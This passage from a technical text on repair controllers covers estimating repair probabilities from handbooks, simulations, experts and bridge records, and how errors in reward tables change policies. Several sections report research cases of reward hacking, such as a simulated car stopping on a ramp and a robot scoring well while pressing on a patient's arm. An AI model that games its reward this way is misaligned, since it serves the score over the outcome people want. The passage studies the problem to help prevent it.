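Reliability handbooks are most useful for the baseline transition matrix. The US military's MIL-HDBK-217, for example, gives failure rates for electronic parts and adjusts them for conditions such as temperature. A rate of one failure per million hours becomes a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per step for a controller that acts once a minute.

If a handbook gives an average repair time, a designer can convert it into a repair probability. An average of ten steps gives a ρ of 0.1. This conversion treats a slow repair as an unreliable one. A repair that always takes ten steps has the same average as one with a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, but the unreliable repair still has a 35% chance of being unfinished after ten steps. The average also leaves out repairs that never fix the fault.

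A simulation can measure ρ directly if it models both the fault and the repair's effect on it. The designer creates the fault many times, applies the repair and counts how often the system recovers. With 1,000 trials and a true rate of 60%, the standard error is only 1.5 percentage points, but this covers only random variation between trials. If the simulated faults are milder than the real ones, the estimate will be wrong, and running more trials won't correct it.

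Simulations often compare controllers instead. Joshi, Sanders and colleagues (2006) simulated an e-commerce system and found that their recovery controller, which planned using proven bounds on the cost of recovery, easily beat one that used rules of thumb. Joshi (2007), in *Stochastic-Model-Driven Adaptation and Recovery in Distributed Systems*, describes a tool that uses the same approach to choose at each point between gathering more information and attempting a repair. As with the digital twin, better results in simulation don't show how often a repair would work on the real system.

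Deliberately breaking a real system gives more accurate repair probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomic Network Repair*, Littman, Ravi and colleagues (2004) wrote a program that damaged a computer's network settings in one of seven ways, about once every two minutes. A second program tried to restore the connection as quickly as possible, using 12 tests and 3 repairs, and learned from the results.

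After 95 repairs, or about 14 per fault, it had learned a sensible policy. It renewed the computer's network lease only when three separate tests had failed, and otherwise it usually tried a low-cost repair before a high-cost one. In two situations it tried the high-cost repair first, which Littman and colleagues attributed to too little exploration.

This kind of experiment measures whether repairs work on the faults that somebody thought to create, but not how common those faults are in normal use. The seven faults were equally likely because the program picked them at random.

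### Assuming that the right repair always works

Some controllers have no repair probabilities between 0 and 1. In the model Littman and colleagues used for planning, a repair either always works on a given fault or never does. All the uncertainty is about which fault the system has. They give a small example with assumed costs, in milliseconds, and assumed chances of 25% for fault A and 75% for fault B:

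| Repair | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the lease | Works, 2,500 | Fails, 1,000 |
| Use the cached address | Fails, 10,000 | Works, 25,000 |
| Fix the address | Works, 20,000 | Works, 20,000 |

A test that takes 50 milliseconds can tell the two faults apart. Running it first and then choosing the fastest repair that works takes 50 + 0.25 × 2,500 + 0.75 × 20,000 = 15,675 milliseconds on average. Renewing the lease first, and fixing the address if that fails, takes an average of 16,375 milliseconds. Fixing the address straight away takes 20,000 milliseconds.

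The assumed 25% chance of fault A hardly matters here, because the test is reliable and carries only a small penalty. Recalculating with other values shows that testing first is best whenever that chance is between about 0.3% and 95%. The assumption that the right repair always works matters more, because under it the controller gains nothing by trying the same repair twice.

The spacecraft controller by Nasir and colleagues has parameters for two success probabilities, one for switching to other hardware and one for switching to a different control law. In their case study, based on a space telescope that lost three of its four reaction wheels, they assume that every switch works. The spacecraft can then reach any configuration in one step, so the controller picks the one with the highest reward and doesn't need value iteration.

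This assumption is milder than it looks. If every switch had the same 80% chance of working, and a failed switch changed nothing, the best configuration to aim for would stay the same, though the controller would need more attempts to reach it. The assumption would matter if some switches were less reliable than others, or if the spacecraft couldn't undo a switch.

A model can also assume certainty less visibly. *Computer-Assisted Troubleshooting for Efficient Off-board Diagnosis* (Warnquist, 2011) describes a system that recommends tests and repairs to truck mechanics to keep the expected total cost low. It stops when the estimated probability that the truck has no faults reaches 1. The estimate can reach 1 only if the model treats some tests or repairs as certain.

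### Asking experts

Roger Cooke's "classical method" (1991) is a well-known way of combining expert estimates that also tests the experts. Each expert gives ranges for the unknown quantities and for some quantities whose true values the organiser already knows. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges for known quantities, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and only five do. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 600 tries, so this expert's estimates would get very little weight.

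For repair probabilities, the test questions must cover something with a known answer, such as how fast parts wear out. An expert who answers them well may still misjudge a repair that nobody has tried.

Bridge engineers have used Markov models to plan maintenance since the 1990s, so they have more experience than most with setting repair probabilities without repair records. Gaspar and Lubloy's *Adaptation of Pontis Prediction Model to Hungarian Conditions* describes how Hungary adopted Pontis, an American system for planning bridge repairs. Pontis needs the probability that each part of a bridge will move from one condition to another over two years, both with and without repairs.

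To estimate decay, the Hungarian team asked how many years it would take for half of a given type of bridge part to get worse by one grade, instead of asking for probabilities. An answer of T years means the chance of staying in the same grade for two years is 0.5 to the power 2/T. An answer of 7 years gives 82%, and 22 years gives 94%.

### Comparing the experts with bridge records

The team also had inspection records, so they could compare the two. For concrete slabs, these are the chances of staying in the same condition for two years:

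| Condition | American experts | Hungarian experts | Hungarian experts and records combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82% | 87% | 66% |
| 2 | 84% | 94% | 88% |
| 3 | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| 4 | 88% | 91% | 98% |
| 5 (worst) | 88% | 88% | 96% |

The experts expected half of the slabs in the best condition to get worse within 10 years, but the combined figure is 3 years. For condition 4, the experts said 14 years, but the combined figure is 65. The records alone must have been even further from the experts' answers, since the combined figures include those answers.

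Neither side is clearly right. The team calculated the transition rates assuming that nobody had repaired the bridges between inspections. Unrecorded repairs make slabs seem to last longer than they do, which could explain much of the 65 years, but they can't explain why slabs left the best condition so quickly. The experts were probably too optimistic about that, unless inspectors were marking down new slabs for trivial defects.

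In the combined figures, the experts' opinion had the same weight as data from 1,000 bridges, which is hard to justify. The team questioned 20 experts in 1996 and 10 in 1998, and the two groups' estimates for slabs in the best condition were 84% and 91%. Two samples of 1,000 bridges would typically differ by a point or two. A gap of 7 points is more typical of two samples of about 50 bridges.

The team eventually left the records out because some of the combined figures made no sense when compared across conditions and environments, and because the experts' figures were much closer to the American ones. But the American figures were also expert opinions, so this agreement isn't strong evidence that either was accurate. Gaspar and Lubloy say the 1998 answers were closer to the American values than the 1996 answers, and take this as a sign of greater care. For concrete slabs, though, the average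 difference rose from 3.6 points in 1996 to 5.8 points in 1998.

Predicting the effect of repairs proved harder. The experts broadly agreed with each other about decay, but their estimates of what a repair would achieve varied widely. Here are the estimated chances that a repair returns a concrete slab to the best condition, using the first repair listed for each starting condition:

| Starting condition | American experts | Hungarian experts, 1996 | Hungarian experts, 1998 | Final value |
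|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 79% | 79% | 64% |
| 3 | 19% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| 4 | 28% | 49% | 23% | 32% |
| 5 | 63% | 49% | 37% | 53% |

For condition 3, one group's estimate is three times the other's. The two countries don't use exactly the same repairs, which explains some of the difference, but it can't explain why the Hungarian estimate for condition 4 fell from 49% to 23% in two years. Gaspar and Lubloy suggest that even experienced engineers hadn't seen many major repairs on every type of bridge. The team averaged the American and Hungarian figures, but couldn't check the result because the national database contained too few repairs to analyse.

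The experts also allowed for partial repairs. According to the American figures, repairing a slab in the worst condition has a 63% chance of returning it to the best condition, a 33% chance of bringing it to condition 2 and a 4% chance of bringing it to condition 3. A controller that reduced this to ρ = 0.63 would treat the other 37% of repairs as having no effect, although in these figures every repair improves the slab.

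### When the records are no better

Larger databases have not settled how well bridge repairs work. *BrM Quantity-Based Bridge Element Deterioration/Improvement Modeling and Software Tools* (Fu and Bryk, 2024) reviews several attempts to estimate these probabilities from inspections. In Michigan, the method built into Pontis produced impossible probabilities for steel girders, including −0.28, and Pontis replaced the negative values with zero. It also gave girders in the worst condition a 13% chance of returning to the best condition within two years without any repair.

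The biggest study Fu and Bryk discuss covered 219,383 bridges in 12 Midwestern states. It found that concrete decks took 20.8 years to leave the best condition in Illinois and 187.7 years in neighbouring Indiana, where the climate and construction methods are similar. Fu and Bryk don't find that difference believable.

In the same study, researchers examined whether major repairs slowed later decay. Recently repaired decks took 36.5 years to fall from condition 2 to condition 3, compared with 24.5 years for all decks. But they fell from condition 3 to condition 4 slightly faster than average, in 12.1 years instead of 13.8. The researchers had expected a bigger benefit, and suspected that the states had unreliable records of which bridges had received major work. Wisconsin DOT's report on the study describes a significant effort to gather, merge and clean the data.

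Caltrans, California's transportation department, had a similar problem. It says its past attempts to measure decay from inspections were inconclusive because maintenance work offset the decay.

None of these studies compares an expert's repair probability with a later count of successful repairs. The best available evidence is indirect. Experts disagreed much more about repairs than about decay, and even their decay estimates were sometimes far from the records.

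### When failures are rare

Expert estimates can still be the best option, because success rates from short repair records are also inaccurate. If a repair works 60% of the time, the standard error of the observed success rate after n attempts is √(0.24/n), or about 15 percentage points after 11 attempts. An expert whose estimates are typically wrong by 15 points is therefore about as useful as a record of 11 attempts.

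If the fault happens once every two years, it would take 22 years to collect 11 repair attempts. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points would take 96 attempts, or 192 years. For a fault that happens every day, the repair record gives a better estimate than the expert in less than two weeks.

Experts have seldom seen rare faults either, so their errors may be larger than 15 points. If an expert's typical error is 30 points, their estimate is less accurate than one based on three repair attempts.

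Experts are most useful for identifying repairs that can't work. An engineer who understands the system knows that correcting a sensor's offset won't stiffen a weak spring, and can confidently set that repair's probability to zero. Learning the same thing from repair records takes much longer. Even after 20 failed attempts in a row, a success rate as high as 14% is still consistent with the data at the usual 95% level.

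## Setting the reward table, and what errors in it do

A repair probability has a true value that could be measured with enough trials. Rewards are harder to set because they describe what somebody wants, so the designer has to decide what counts as a good result before any reward value can be right or wrong.

### Costs and scores

Rewards are easiest to defend when they stand for money or time. Suppose each step of the two-state machine lasts an hour. A healthy machine produces $500 worth of parts per hour, a reset takes $250 of a technician's time, and a replacement costs $1,000 in parts and labor. Dividing these amounts by 500 gives the reward table from the first example, where resetting is better if a replacement costs more than 2.26, or about $1,130. If two engineers disagree about which repair to use, they can check invoices to see whether a replacement costs more than that.

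Maintenance researchers often build rewards this way. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (Tian and Shone, 2026) models a single repairer who travels between machines. Each machine costs more per unit of time as it deteriorates, and a machine in perfect condition costs nothing. Repairs earn no reward of their own and help only by lowering later costs.

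In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) simulate six bearings that share one maintenance crew. Each running bearing costs 1 per step, each service costs 25, and each failure incurs a penalty. The first two numbers could come from a company's accounts, but the penalty represents the operator's tolerance of risk. That is a matter of judgement, so they try five values from 100 to 10,000.

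In this cost table, a failed bearing costs nothing after the initial penalty, and there is no term for the work a running bearing does. Keeping all six bearings running for the full 8,000 steps costs about 49,000, if each service makes a bearing as good as new. Letting all six fail and never repairing them costs about 7,500 plus six penalties, or 37,500 when the penalty is 5,000. Letting them all fail is therefore cheaper than keeping them running at four of the five penalties.

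Lee and colleagues found that controllers trained by trial and error had lower costs than their planner when penalties were low, but still allowed some failures when penalties were high. The missing term probably explains part of the first result. Their planner has a separate rule that forbids failures, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect its choices. Such a rule is useful when nobody can say how large the penalty should be, provided that some plan can satisfy the rule.

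The rewards in the digital-twin table have no units, but they can be compared with each other. When a sensor is noisy, down-weighting sensor A scores 1.2 more than doing nothing, so attempting the repair is worth as much as 1.2 healthy steps, even if it fails.

Rewarding the controller for down-weighting a noisy sensor could be reasonable even before the sensor recovers, because down-weighting immediately improves the blended reading by an amount a designer could measure. The reward for re-identifying the plant, +0.9 against −1.0 for doing nothing, is harder to justify because the surrogate is still wrong if the refit fails.

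### Paying for the action

Najafi and Mirzaei mostly reward the controller for choosing the repair they think suits the fault. They could instead reward it for the result, a system in the nominal state. The two often lead to the same policy, but the repair probabilities affect them very differently.

The two sensor repairs are the clearest example. They differ only in reward, by 0.1. By the formula for comparing two actions, that has the same effect as a difference in repair probability of 0.1 / (0.99 × 0.488), or about 0.21. Down-weighting sensor A works 60% of the time, so the controller would choose down-weighting sensor B instead only if that worked more than 81% of the time.

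This exchange rate changes with the table. If the repair for sensor A becomes less reliable, noisy periods last longer and the gain from repair grows, so the repair probability has more effect on the choice. The controller switches to sensor B when the probability for sensor A falls to 0.44, a drop of only 0.16.

The three design principles don't explain why the rewards differ by 0.1. Sensor A has more weight in the blended reading, so perhaps down-weighting it seemed more useful. But if that makes the repair more likely to succeed, the difference belongs in the probability table.

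Filtering is at an even greater disadvantage. Its reward is 0.3 lower than that of down-weighting sensor A, so even a filter that worked every time would score 0.88, against 0.99 for down-weighting sensor A.

Rewarding the action also makes failed repairs easy to miss if only the return is monitored. Suppose down-weighting has no effect on the real machine, but the controller keeps doing it because it works according to the table. A noisy period then lasts 65 steps on average instead of 1.65, and the share of time spent in a fault state rises from 0.4% to 6.5%. The expected return falls only from 99.9 to 98.8, because the controller still receives 0.7 for each failed attempt.

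Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest testing for this kind of flaw by taking two histories that people would clearly rank one way and checking that the rewards rank them the same way. The digital-twin table fails this test. Ten steps with a noisy sensor and a repair attempt at every step earn 7.0, while seven healthy steps followed by three in which the controller ignores a noisy sensor earn 5.5. An owner who wants a working system would prefer the second history.

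"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". It reviews 19 papers on self-driving cars and counts at least 13 that break this rule, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the center of its lane or penalizing it for changing lanes. Staying centered and keeping to one lane are usually good driving, but sometimes a car has to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian.

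They also calculated scores under nine of the reward functions. Under seven, a car that drove halfway to its destination and crashed scored higher than one that stayed parked. They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. Even under the strictest function, that limit was 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometer as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

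Action-based rewards are common in maintenance too. *Sequential Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) gives a small reward for replacing a part early, a larger one for replacing it within a preferred window, and a penalty for replacing it late. The designer who chooses the window has therefore largely decided when the part should be replaced. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Condition-Based Maintenance of Multi-Pump Equipment* (2026) mixes the two approaches by adding a bonus for "appropriate maintenance actions" to a reward based on maintenance and operating costs.

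### Paying for the outcome

Now suppose the digital-twin table pays 1 when the system is nominal and 0 in any fault state, and every repair costs 0.1. The transition probabilities stay the same. Solving the model again gives these scores, leaving out the shared γB as before:

| Action | Noisy sensor | Changed dynamics | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Down-weight sensor A | **0.97** | −0.10 | −0.10 |
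| Down-weight sensor B | **0.97** | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Increase filtering | 0.61 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Re-identify the plant | −0.10 | **0.96** | −0.10 |
| Correct the bias | −0.10 | −0.10 | **1.00** |

The policy hardly changes. The controller still re-identifies the plant when the dynamics change and corrects the bias during drift. The only difference is that the two sensor repairs now tie, because nothing in the model distinguishes them. To break the tie, the designer would have to find a real difference in how well they work or what they cost.

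The repair probabilities now matter much more. The gain from repair is larger in every fault state, so a reward difference of 0.1 offsets a much smaller difference in probability:

| Fault | Gain, published table | Probability worth 0.1 of reward | Gain, outcome table | Probability worth 0.1 of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor | 0.488 | 0.21 | 1.796 | 0.06 |
| Changed dynamics | 0.155 | 0.65 | 1.534 | 0.07 |
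| Drift | 0.236 | 0.43 | 1.390 | 0.07 |

With the outcome table, filtering is the best response to a noisy sensor when filtering works more than 60% of the time. But the policy now depends on probabilities that the designer guessed.

The choice of reward table has a bigger effect when the controller can't observe the state. Suppose a sensor may be noisy or the system may be healthy, and the controller will observe the true state at the next step. It should down-weight sensor A once the probability of a noisy sensor exceeds 42% under the published table, or 9% under the outcome table.

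The difference comes mainly from the penalty for needless repairs. In the published table, down-weighting a healthy sensor loses 1.1, which is more than a whole healthy step is worth. In the outcome table, it loses a tenth of a step. Neither figure comes from a measurement, and doubling the outcome table's penalty to 0.2 raises the threshold from 9% to about 17%. But with the outcome table, the designer at least has a clear quantity to estimate, which is how much worse the twin performs for one step if it down-weights a healthy sensor.

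### Changes that can't alter the best policy

Some changes to a reward table do not affect the best policy. The first section mentioned two, multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding the same constant to every reward, and both have short proofs.

The value of a policy is the expected sum of γᵗ × rₜ, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k multiplies the value of every policy by k, because k factors out of the sum. The ranking of the policies therefore stays the same.

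Adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ). Since every policy gains the same amount, their order again stays the same. In the digital twin, adding 1 to all 24 entries adds 100 to every value.

Najafi and Mirzaei halved and doubled their whole reward table and found that the best policy stayed the same. The first proof shows that this must happen, so the check was unnecessary.

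The second proof assumes that the process never ends. If the run instead stops when a repair succeeds, and each step has a reward of −1, the best policy is to finish quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes the reward for each step +1, so the best policy becomes never to repair anything.

Adding a constant to only some of the entries can also change the policy. In the two-state machine, replacing the part is best, and adding 0.5 to every reward does not change that. Adding 0.5 only to the three rewards in the faulty state makes resetting best, even though the differences between the actions in that state stay the same. This happens because a faulty machine now loses less, perhaps because it still does half its work, so a quick repair is worth less. Resetting becomes best once a faulty machine does more than about 22% of a healthy machine's work.

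A third harmless change is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number, Φ, called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each move:

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a long run these additions cancel. Each state's potential is added when the system arrives and subtracted, at the same discount, when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it's the same for every policy.

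Potential-based shaping lets a designer reward successful repairs without changing which action is best. Suppose a replacement in the two-state machine costs 2.5, so that resetting is best. Simply adding a bonus of 1.8 for each successful repair makes replacement best, because it succeeds more often. With shaping, if Φ is 2 for healthy and 0 for faulty, resetting remains best because the controller receives the same 1.8 when the machine recovers but loses 2 when it breaks down and 0.2 for each step it stays healthy.

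Shaping can even produce a correct table of action-based rewards. If Φ is 3 for healthy and 0 for faulty in the original machine, where a replacement costs 2, the average shaped rewards in the faulty state are 0 for waiting, 0.31 for a reset and 0.43 for a replacement. These are the scores from the first section, so the controller can choose correctly by looking only at the immediate reward. Scoring actions directly therefore isn't always a mistake, but the right potential, 3, is the difference between the values of the healthy and faulty states, which the designer knows only after solving the model.

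Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that only three kinds of reward change, alone or combined, keep all policies in the same order: positive scaling, potential-based shaping (which covers adding a constant), and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

Under that last kind, a reward of 0.7 for every attempt to down-weight sensor A is equivalent to a reward of about 1.16 when the next state is nominal and zero otherwise, but only if the repair probability is right. If the repair actually works 30% of the time, the controller still receives 0.7 per attempt under the first scheme, but only about 0.35 on average under the second.

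Many other changes, such as larger penalties for needless repairs, leave the best policy unchanged but can reorder the rest. Two reward tables can therefore have the same best policy but differ in how much better it scores than the alternatives.

### How well experts set rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people a task with only four rewards to set. The participants were mostly graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error. In the task, a simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the creature to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry.

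Each participant chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer gives a reward of 1 whenever the creature isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. The best policy under the submitted rewards failed the task in at least one layout of the grid for 53% of participants. In the easiest layouts 83% of the submissions worked, but only 47% did in the hardest, where food and water were far apart. Booth and colleagues tested the rewards with value iteration, so the failures came from the rewards and not from how the program learned.

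The usual mistake, which 83% of the participants made at some point, was to rank the four situations from best to worst and give each a score that seemed to fit. One participant chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. With these rewards, the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat, because the creature can collect 0.3 at every step by staying near the water, while a trip to the food risks thirst and a walk back at −1 per step. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

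The digital-twin table also scores each situation separately, but it avoids this mistake because the best repair in each fault state earns less than the +1 for doing nothing in the nominal state. The controller therefore always gains by returning to nominal. If re-identifying the plant earned 1.1 instead of 0.9, a system with changed dynamics would be worth more than a healthy one, so the controller would choose the less reliable of two repairs that both earned 1.1.

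Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 sets of rewards on simulated learners with different settings. How well a set worked with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to how well it worked with 0.8 (rank correlation 0.07). One set scored about 13,000 points with 0.99 and 94,000 with 0.8. Part of this difference reflects how fast the program learned, which doesn't matter for value iteration but does matter when a designer adjusts the rewards until a learning program behaves well and then reuses them with another program. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest rewards by trial and error.

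The experiment used one simple game, and the participants had only an hour. Repair engineers might do better with a machine they know well, but they would usually have more than four numbers to set and no known correct answer to check them against.

### Wrong weights and wrong measures

Some errors in a reward table do no harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine flawed reward functions for four simulations (traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment and a video game). They trained programs of different sizes on these functions, then scored the programs with the rewards they treated as correct.

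In five of the nine cases, better optimization of the flawed reward led to a worse true score. The type of error seemed to matter:

| Type of error | Cases | Cases listed as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure of a goal | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, but only in part of the system | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to settle the question, and the table may understate the harm from wrong weights. It lists the video game as harmless, but longer training on the wrongly weighted reward eventually lowered the true score.

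The clearest failure involved a car joining a highway. The true goal was to keep commutes short, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Small programs slowed the traffic a little so the car could join. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed by keeping the other traffic moving quickly but left the car's passengers stuck. Behavior changed suddenly like this in four of the nine cases as the programs grew.

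The flawed rewards usually rose and fell with the true ones, and the two were negatively correlated only in the highway example. So a reward can correlate well with the true one in ordinary use and still be unsafe to maximize.

Value iteration finds the exact best policy for a repair controller's reward table, so the policy will exploit any error in the table as fully as the model allows. A small model limits the damage. The digital twin has 1,296 possible policies, each four lines long, so an engineer could spot an absurd one immediately.

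The insulin simulation also shows how hard it can be to say which reward is correct. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's total expenses as the true goal and health risk as the flawed substitute. Researchers who used the same simulation three years later reversed the two.

### Correcting rewards from feedback

In that later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's reward function and learn a correction to add to it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already treated a hand-written reward as imperfect evidence in *Inverse Reward Design*, using the situations a designer had in mind to infer what the designer actually wanted.

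The newer method trains a policy on the current rewards, then shows a person pairs of runs, one from that policy and one from a reference policy such as an older controller. The person picks the better run in each pair. If the designer's rewards already agree with that choice, the method is designed to leave them unchanged. If they disagree, it favors lowering the rewards in the worse run over raising those in the better one, because designers often set the reward for something undesirable too high. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

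In the digital twin, a run full of useless sensor repairs would rank below a run with a healthy system, and the correction would reduce the +0.7 reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, COVID and insulin simulations and a small grid world. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning the rewards from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons. However, a program made the comparisons using the true rewards, with some random errors. People might be less consistent or not notice the difference between two long runs. In the insulin simulation, training longer on the corrected rewards eventually made the results worse.

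*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses similar comparisons to measure how closely a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. According to the paper, this measurement could mislead a designer if people's answers don't reflect what they really think.

Language models can now write rewards too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, and revises the function based on the results. Of the 30 design choices tested for this process, only four clearly helped, and most of those were simple, such as summarizing the feedback.

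Some of the resulting policies scored well but behaved badly. On simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 policies reached at least 75% of the reference score for walking or crawling, and the two raters found all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts reached similar scores by hopping backwards and rocking in place. In another task, a robot earned a high score for scratching a patient's itch, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. People who judged such tasks from video often disagreed with the score, partly because force is hard to see. A repair controller is similarly hard to judge if its owner can see which repairs it attempts but not whether they work.

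### The case for a scored table

Najafi and Mirzaei defend their approach by saying that the reward entries have a "direct physical interpretation" and that the finished policy is a lookup table with four rows. The table of 24 numbers is easier to read than their earlier multi-criteria scoring. An engineer can read the drift column, see that bias correction has the highest score, and object if that seems wrong.

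This is an advantage, especially when a safety reviewer has to approve the controller, but it applies more to the order of the rewards than to their sizes. A reviewer can check that bias correction should have a higher reward than filtering during drift, but can't check that the reward should be 0.8 rather than 0.6. In an outcome-based table, the reviewer has fewer numbers to check and can compare each one with a cost, but can't read the policy directly from the table.

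Action-based rewards also protect the policy from errors in the repair probabilities. When Najafi and Mirzaei reduced all their repair probabilities to a tenth of their original values, the best repair for each fault stayed the same. A designer who knows which repair suits each fault, but can only guess how often it works, may reasonably want this. If the controller can observe the state, though, that designer could replace the reward table with a four-line list of repairs. If it can't, the controller has to balance the risk of a needless repair against the risk of a missed fault, and the sizes of the rewards determine how probable a fault must be before the controller attempts a repair.

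## What a wrong repair probability costs

If all five repairs in the digital twin worked a tenth as often as the table assumes, the controller would still choose the right repairs, as Najafi and Mirzaei found. But the system would spend 4.0% of its time in a fault state instead of 0.4%.

A wrong repair probability can do harm in two ways. The controller may choose a worse repair than it would have chosen with the right probability. It may also choose the right repair while the forecast is wrong, so that faults last longer than the designer expected. Regret, the value lost by running one policy instead of the best policy for the true system, measures only the first kind of harm.

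Re-identifying the plant is an example of the second kind, since no other repair can fix changed dynamics. If re-identification never works on the real machine, the value of starting in that fault falls from 99.77 to 98.59 and the time spent in fault states rises to 1.5%. The regret is zero because no other action on the controller's list would have done better, though an action missing from the list, such as calling an engineer, might have.

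### Too high and too low

If the designer's table makes a useless repair look best, the controller tries it, fails, stays in the same state and tries it again. If the repair really had the 0.6 chance of success listed in the table, the probability of ten failures in a row would be about one in 10,000. But a fixed policy does not change in response to the failures, so the controller tries the same repair an eleventh time.

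Underestimating ρ shrinks the expected benefit of a repair, γ × ρ × G, but not its cost. The controller may then choose a higher-cost repair that looks more reliable, or wait if no repair looks worthwhile.

The two-state machine from the first section shows both. Its reset costs 0.5 and its replacement costs 2. The losses below are for a machine that starts faulty. In every row, the replacement actually works 90% of the time.

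| Designer's table | Truth | What the controller does | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset works 40% | 30% | Resets instead of replacing | 0.50 |
| Reset works 30% | 40% | Replaces instead of resetting | 0.52 |
| Reset works 40% | Never | Resets forever | 9.30 |
| Reset works 10%, replacement 40% | 30% and 90% | Waits forever | 4.30 |

Small overestimates and underestimates reduce the reward by about the same amount. The large overestimate is the worst of the four errors. The controller incurs a penalty for every useless reset while the machine stays broken, so it would do better to wait.

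The result in the last row occurs only if the designer underestimates both repair probabilities. If the operator never repairs anything, a healthy machine is worth 5.26 and a faulty one is worth nothing, so a successful repair gains 5.26. A reset is then worth trying if it works more than 10.6% of the time, and a replacement if it works more than 42% of the time. The designer's estimates are just below these two thresholds.

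An overestimated repair probability is also easier to notice later than an underestimated one, because the log fills with failed repairs. If the probability is set too low, the controller may never try the repair, so the log will have no evidence that the table is wrong.

### A sensor repair that never works

If sensor B were always the noisy one in the digital twin, down-weighting sensor A would never fix the fault. It might do harm by giving sensor B more weight, but we assume here that it has no effect. The controller's table would still list a repair probability of 0.6, and the controller would keep choosing the same repair.

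A noisy period then lasts 65 steps on average, and the share of time in a fault state rises from 0.4% to 6.5%. Sensors become noisy about once in every 1,000 nominal steps, so for every 1,000 nominal steps there are about 65 noisy ones, plus nearly 4 with one of the other two faults. That makes 69 fault steps out of 1,069, or 6.5%. When the repair works as listed in the table, there are only 1.7 noisy steps and 2.7 others for every 1,000 nominal steps, or 0.4%.

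The average reward per step falls only from 0.999 to 0.981, because the table assigns a reward of 0.7 to each failed attempt. A controller that ignored noisy sensors would leave the machine in the same condition and average 0.908.

When the machine starts in the nominal state, the value of the controller's policy drops from the planned 99.91 to 98.82. When it starts with a noisy sensor, the value drops from 99.42 to 87.27. The best policy for this machine would down-weight sensor B, which still works 60% of the time, and its values from the same two starting states are 99.90 and 99.24. The regret is therefore about 1.1 from the nominal state and 12.0 from the noisy-sensor state.

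The switching point of 0.44 for sensor A, also mentioned in the previous section, is where the two repairs score the same:

0.7 + 0.99 × ρ × G = 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.6 × G

which gives ρ = 0.6 − 0.1/(0.99 × G). The gain G itself depends on the policy, but at the switching point both policies have the same value, so either will do. Under the policy that uses sensor B, G is 0.649, and the answer is 0.444. (Using the original gain of 0.488 would give 0.39, which is too low, because the gain grows as the repair gets worse.)

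The next table shows what happens if the controller keeps using sensor A whatever the true probability is. The designer expects a value of 99.4 from the fault in every row.

| True ρ for sensor A | Better repair | Time in a fault state | Value from a noisy sensor | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Sensor A | 0.43% | 99.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Sensor A | 0.46% | 99.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Sensor B | 0.51% | 99.2 | 0.1 |
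| 0.3 | Sensor B | 0.59% | 98.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | Sensor B | 0.74% | 98.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | Sensor B | 1.15% | 97.3 | 2.0 |
| 0 | Sensor B | 6.5% | 87.3 | 12.0 |

The damage is mild until ρ falls below 0.1. Going from 0.1 to zero does five times as much damage as the entire decrease before it, because the time a repair takes grows roughly as 1/ρ. A designer can probably tolerate not knowing whether a repair works 40% or 60% of the time here, but not knowing whether it works at all is much more serious.

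For the controller that sees the true state, performance does not fall linearly when all the repair probabilities are scaled down together, although Najafi and Mirzaei describe the relationship as approximately linear. Halving every probability lowers the exact value by 0.08, from 99.91 to 99.83. Cutting them to a tenth of the original lowers it by another 0.55.

In this model, underestimating the repair probability for sensor A reduces reward only slightly. Suppose the repair works 60% of the time and the designer enters 0.4. The controller down-weights sensor B instead, which works equally well but earns slightly less, and the regret from the fault is 0.18. Entering an even lower number would not increase the regret, because the controller has another good repair available.

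### The simulation lemma

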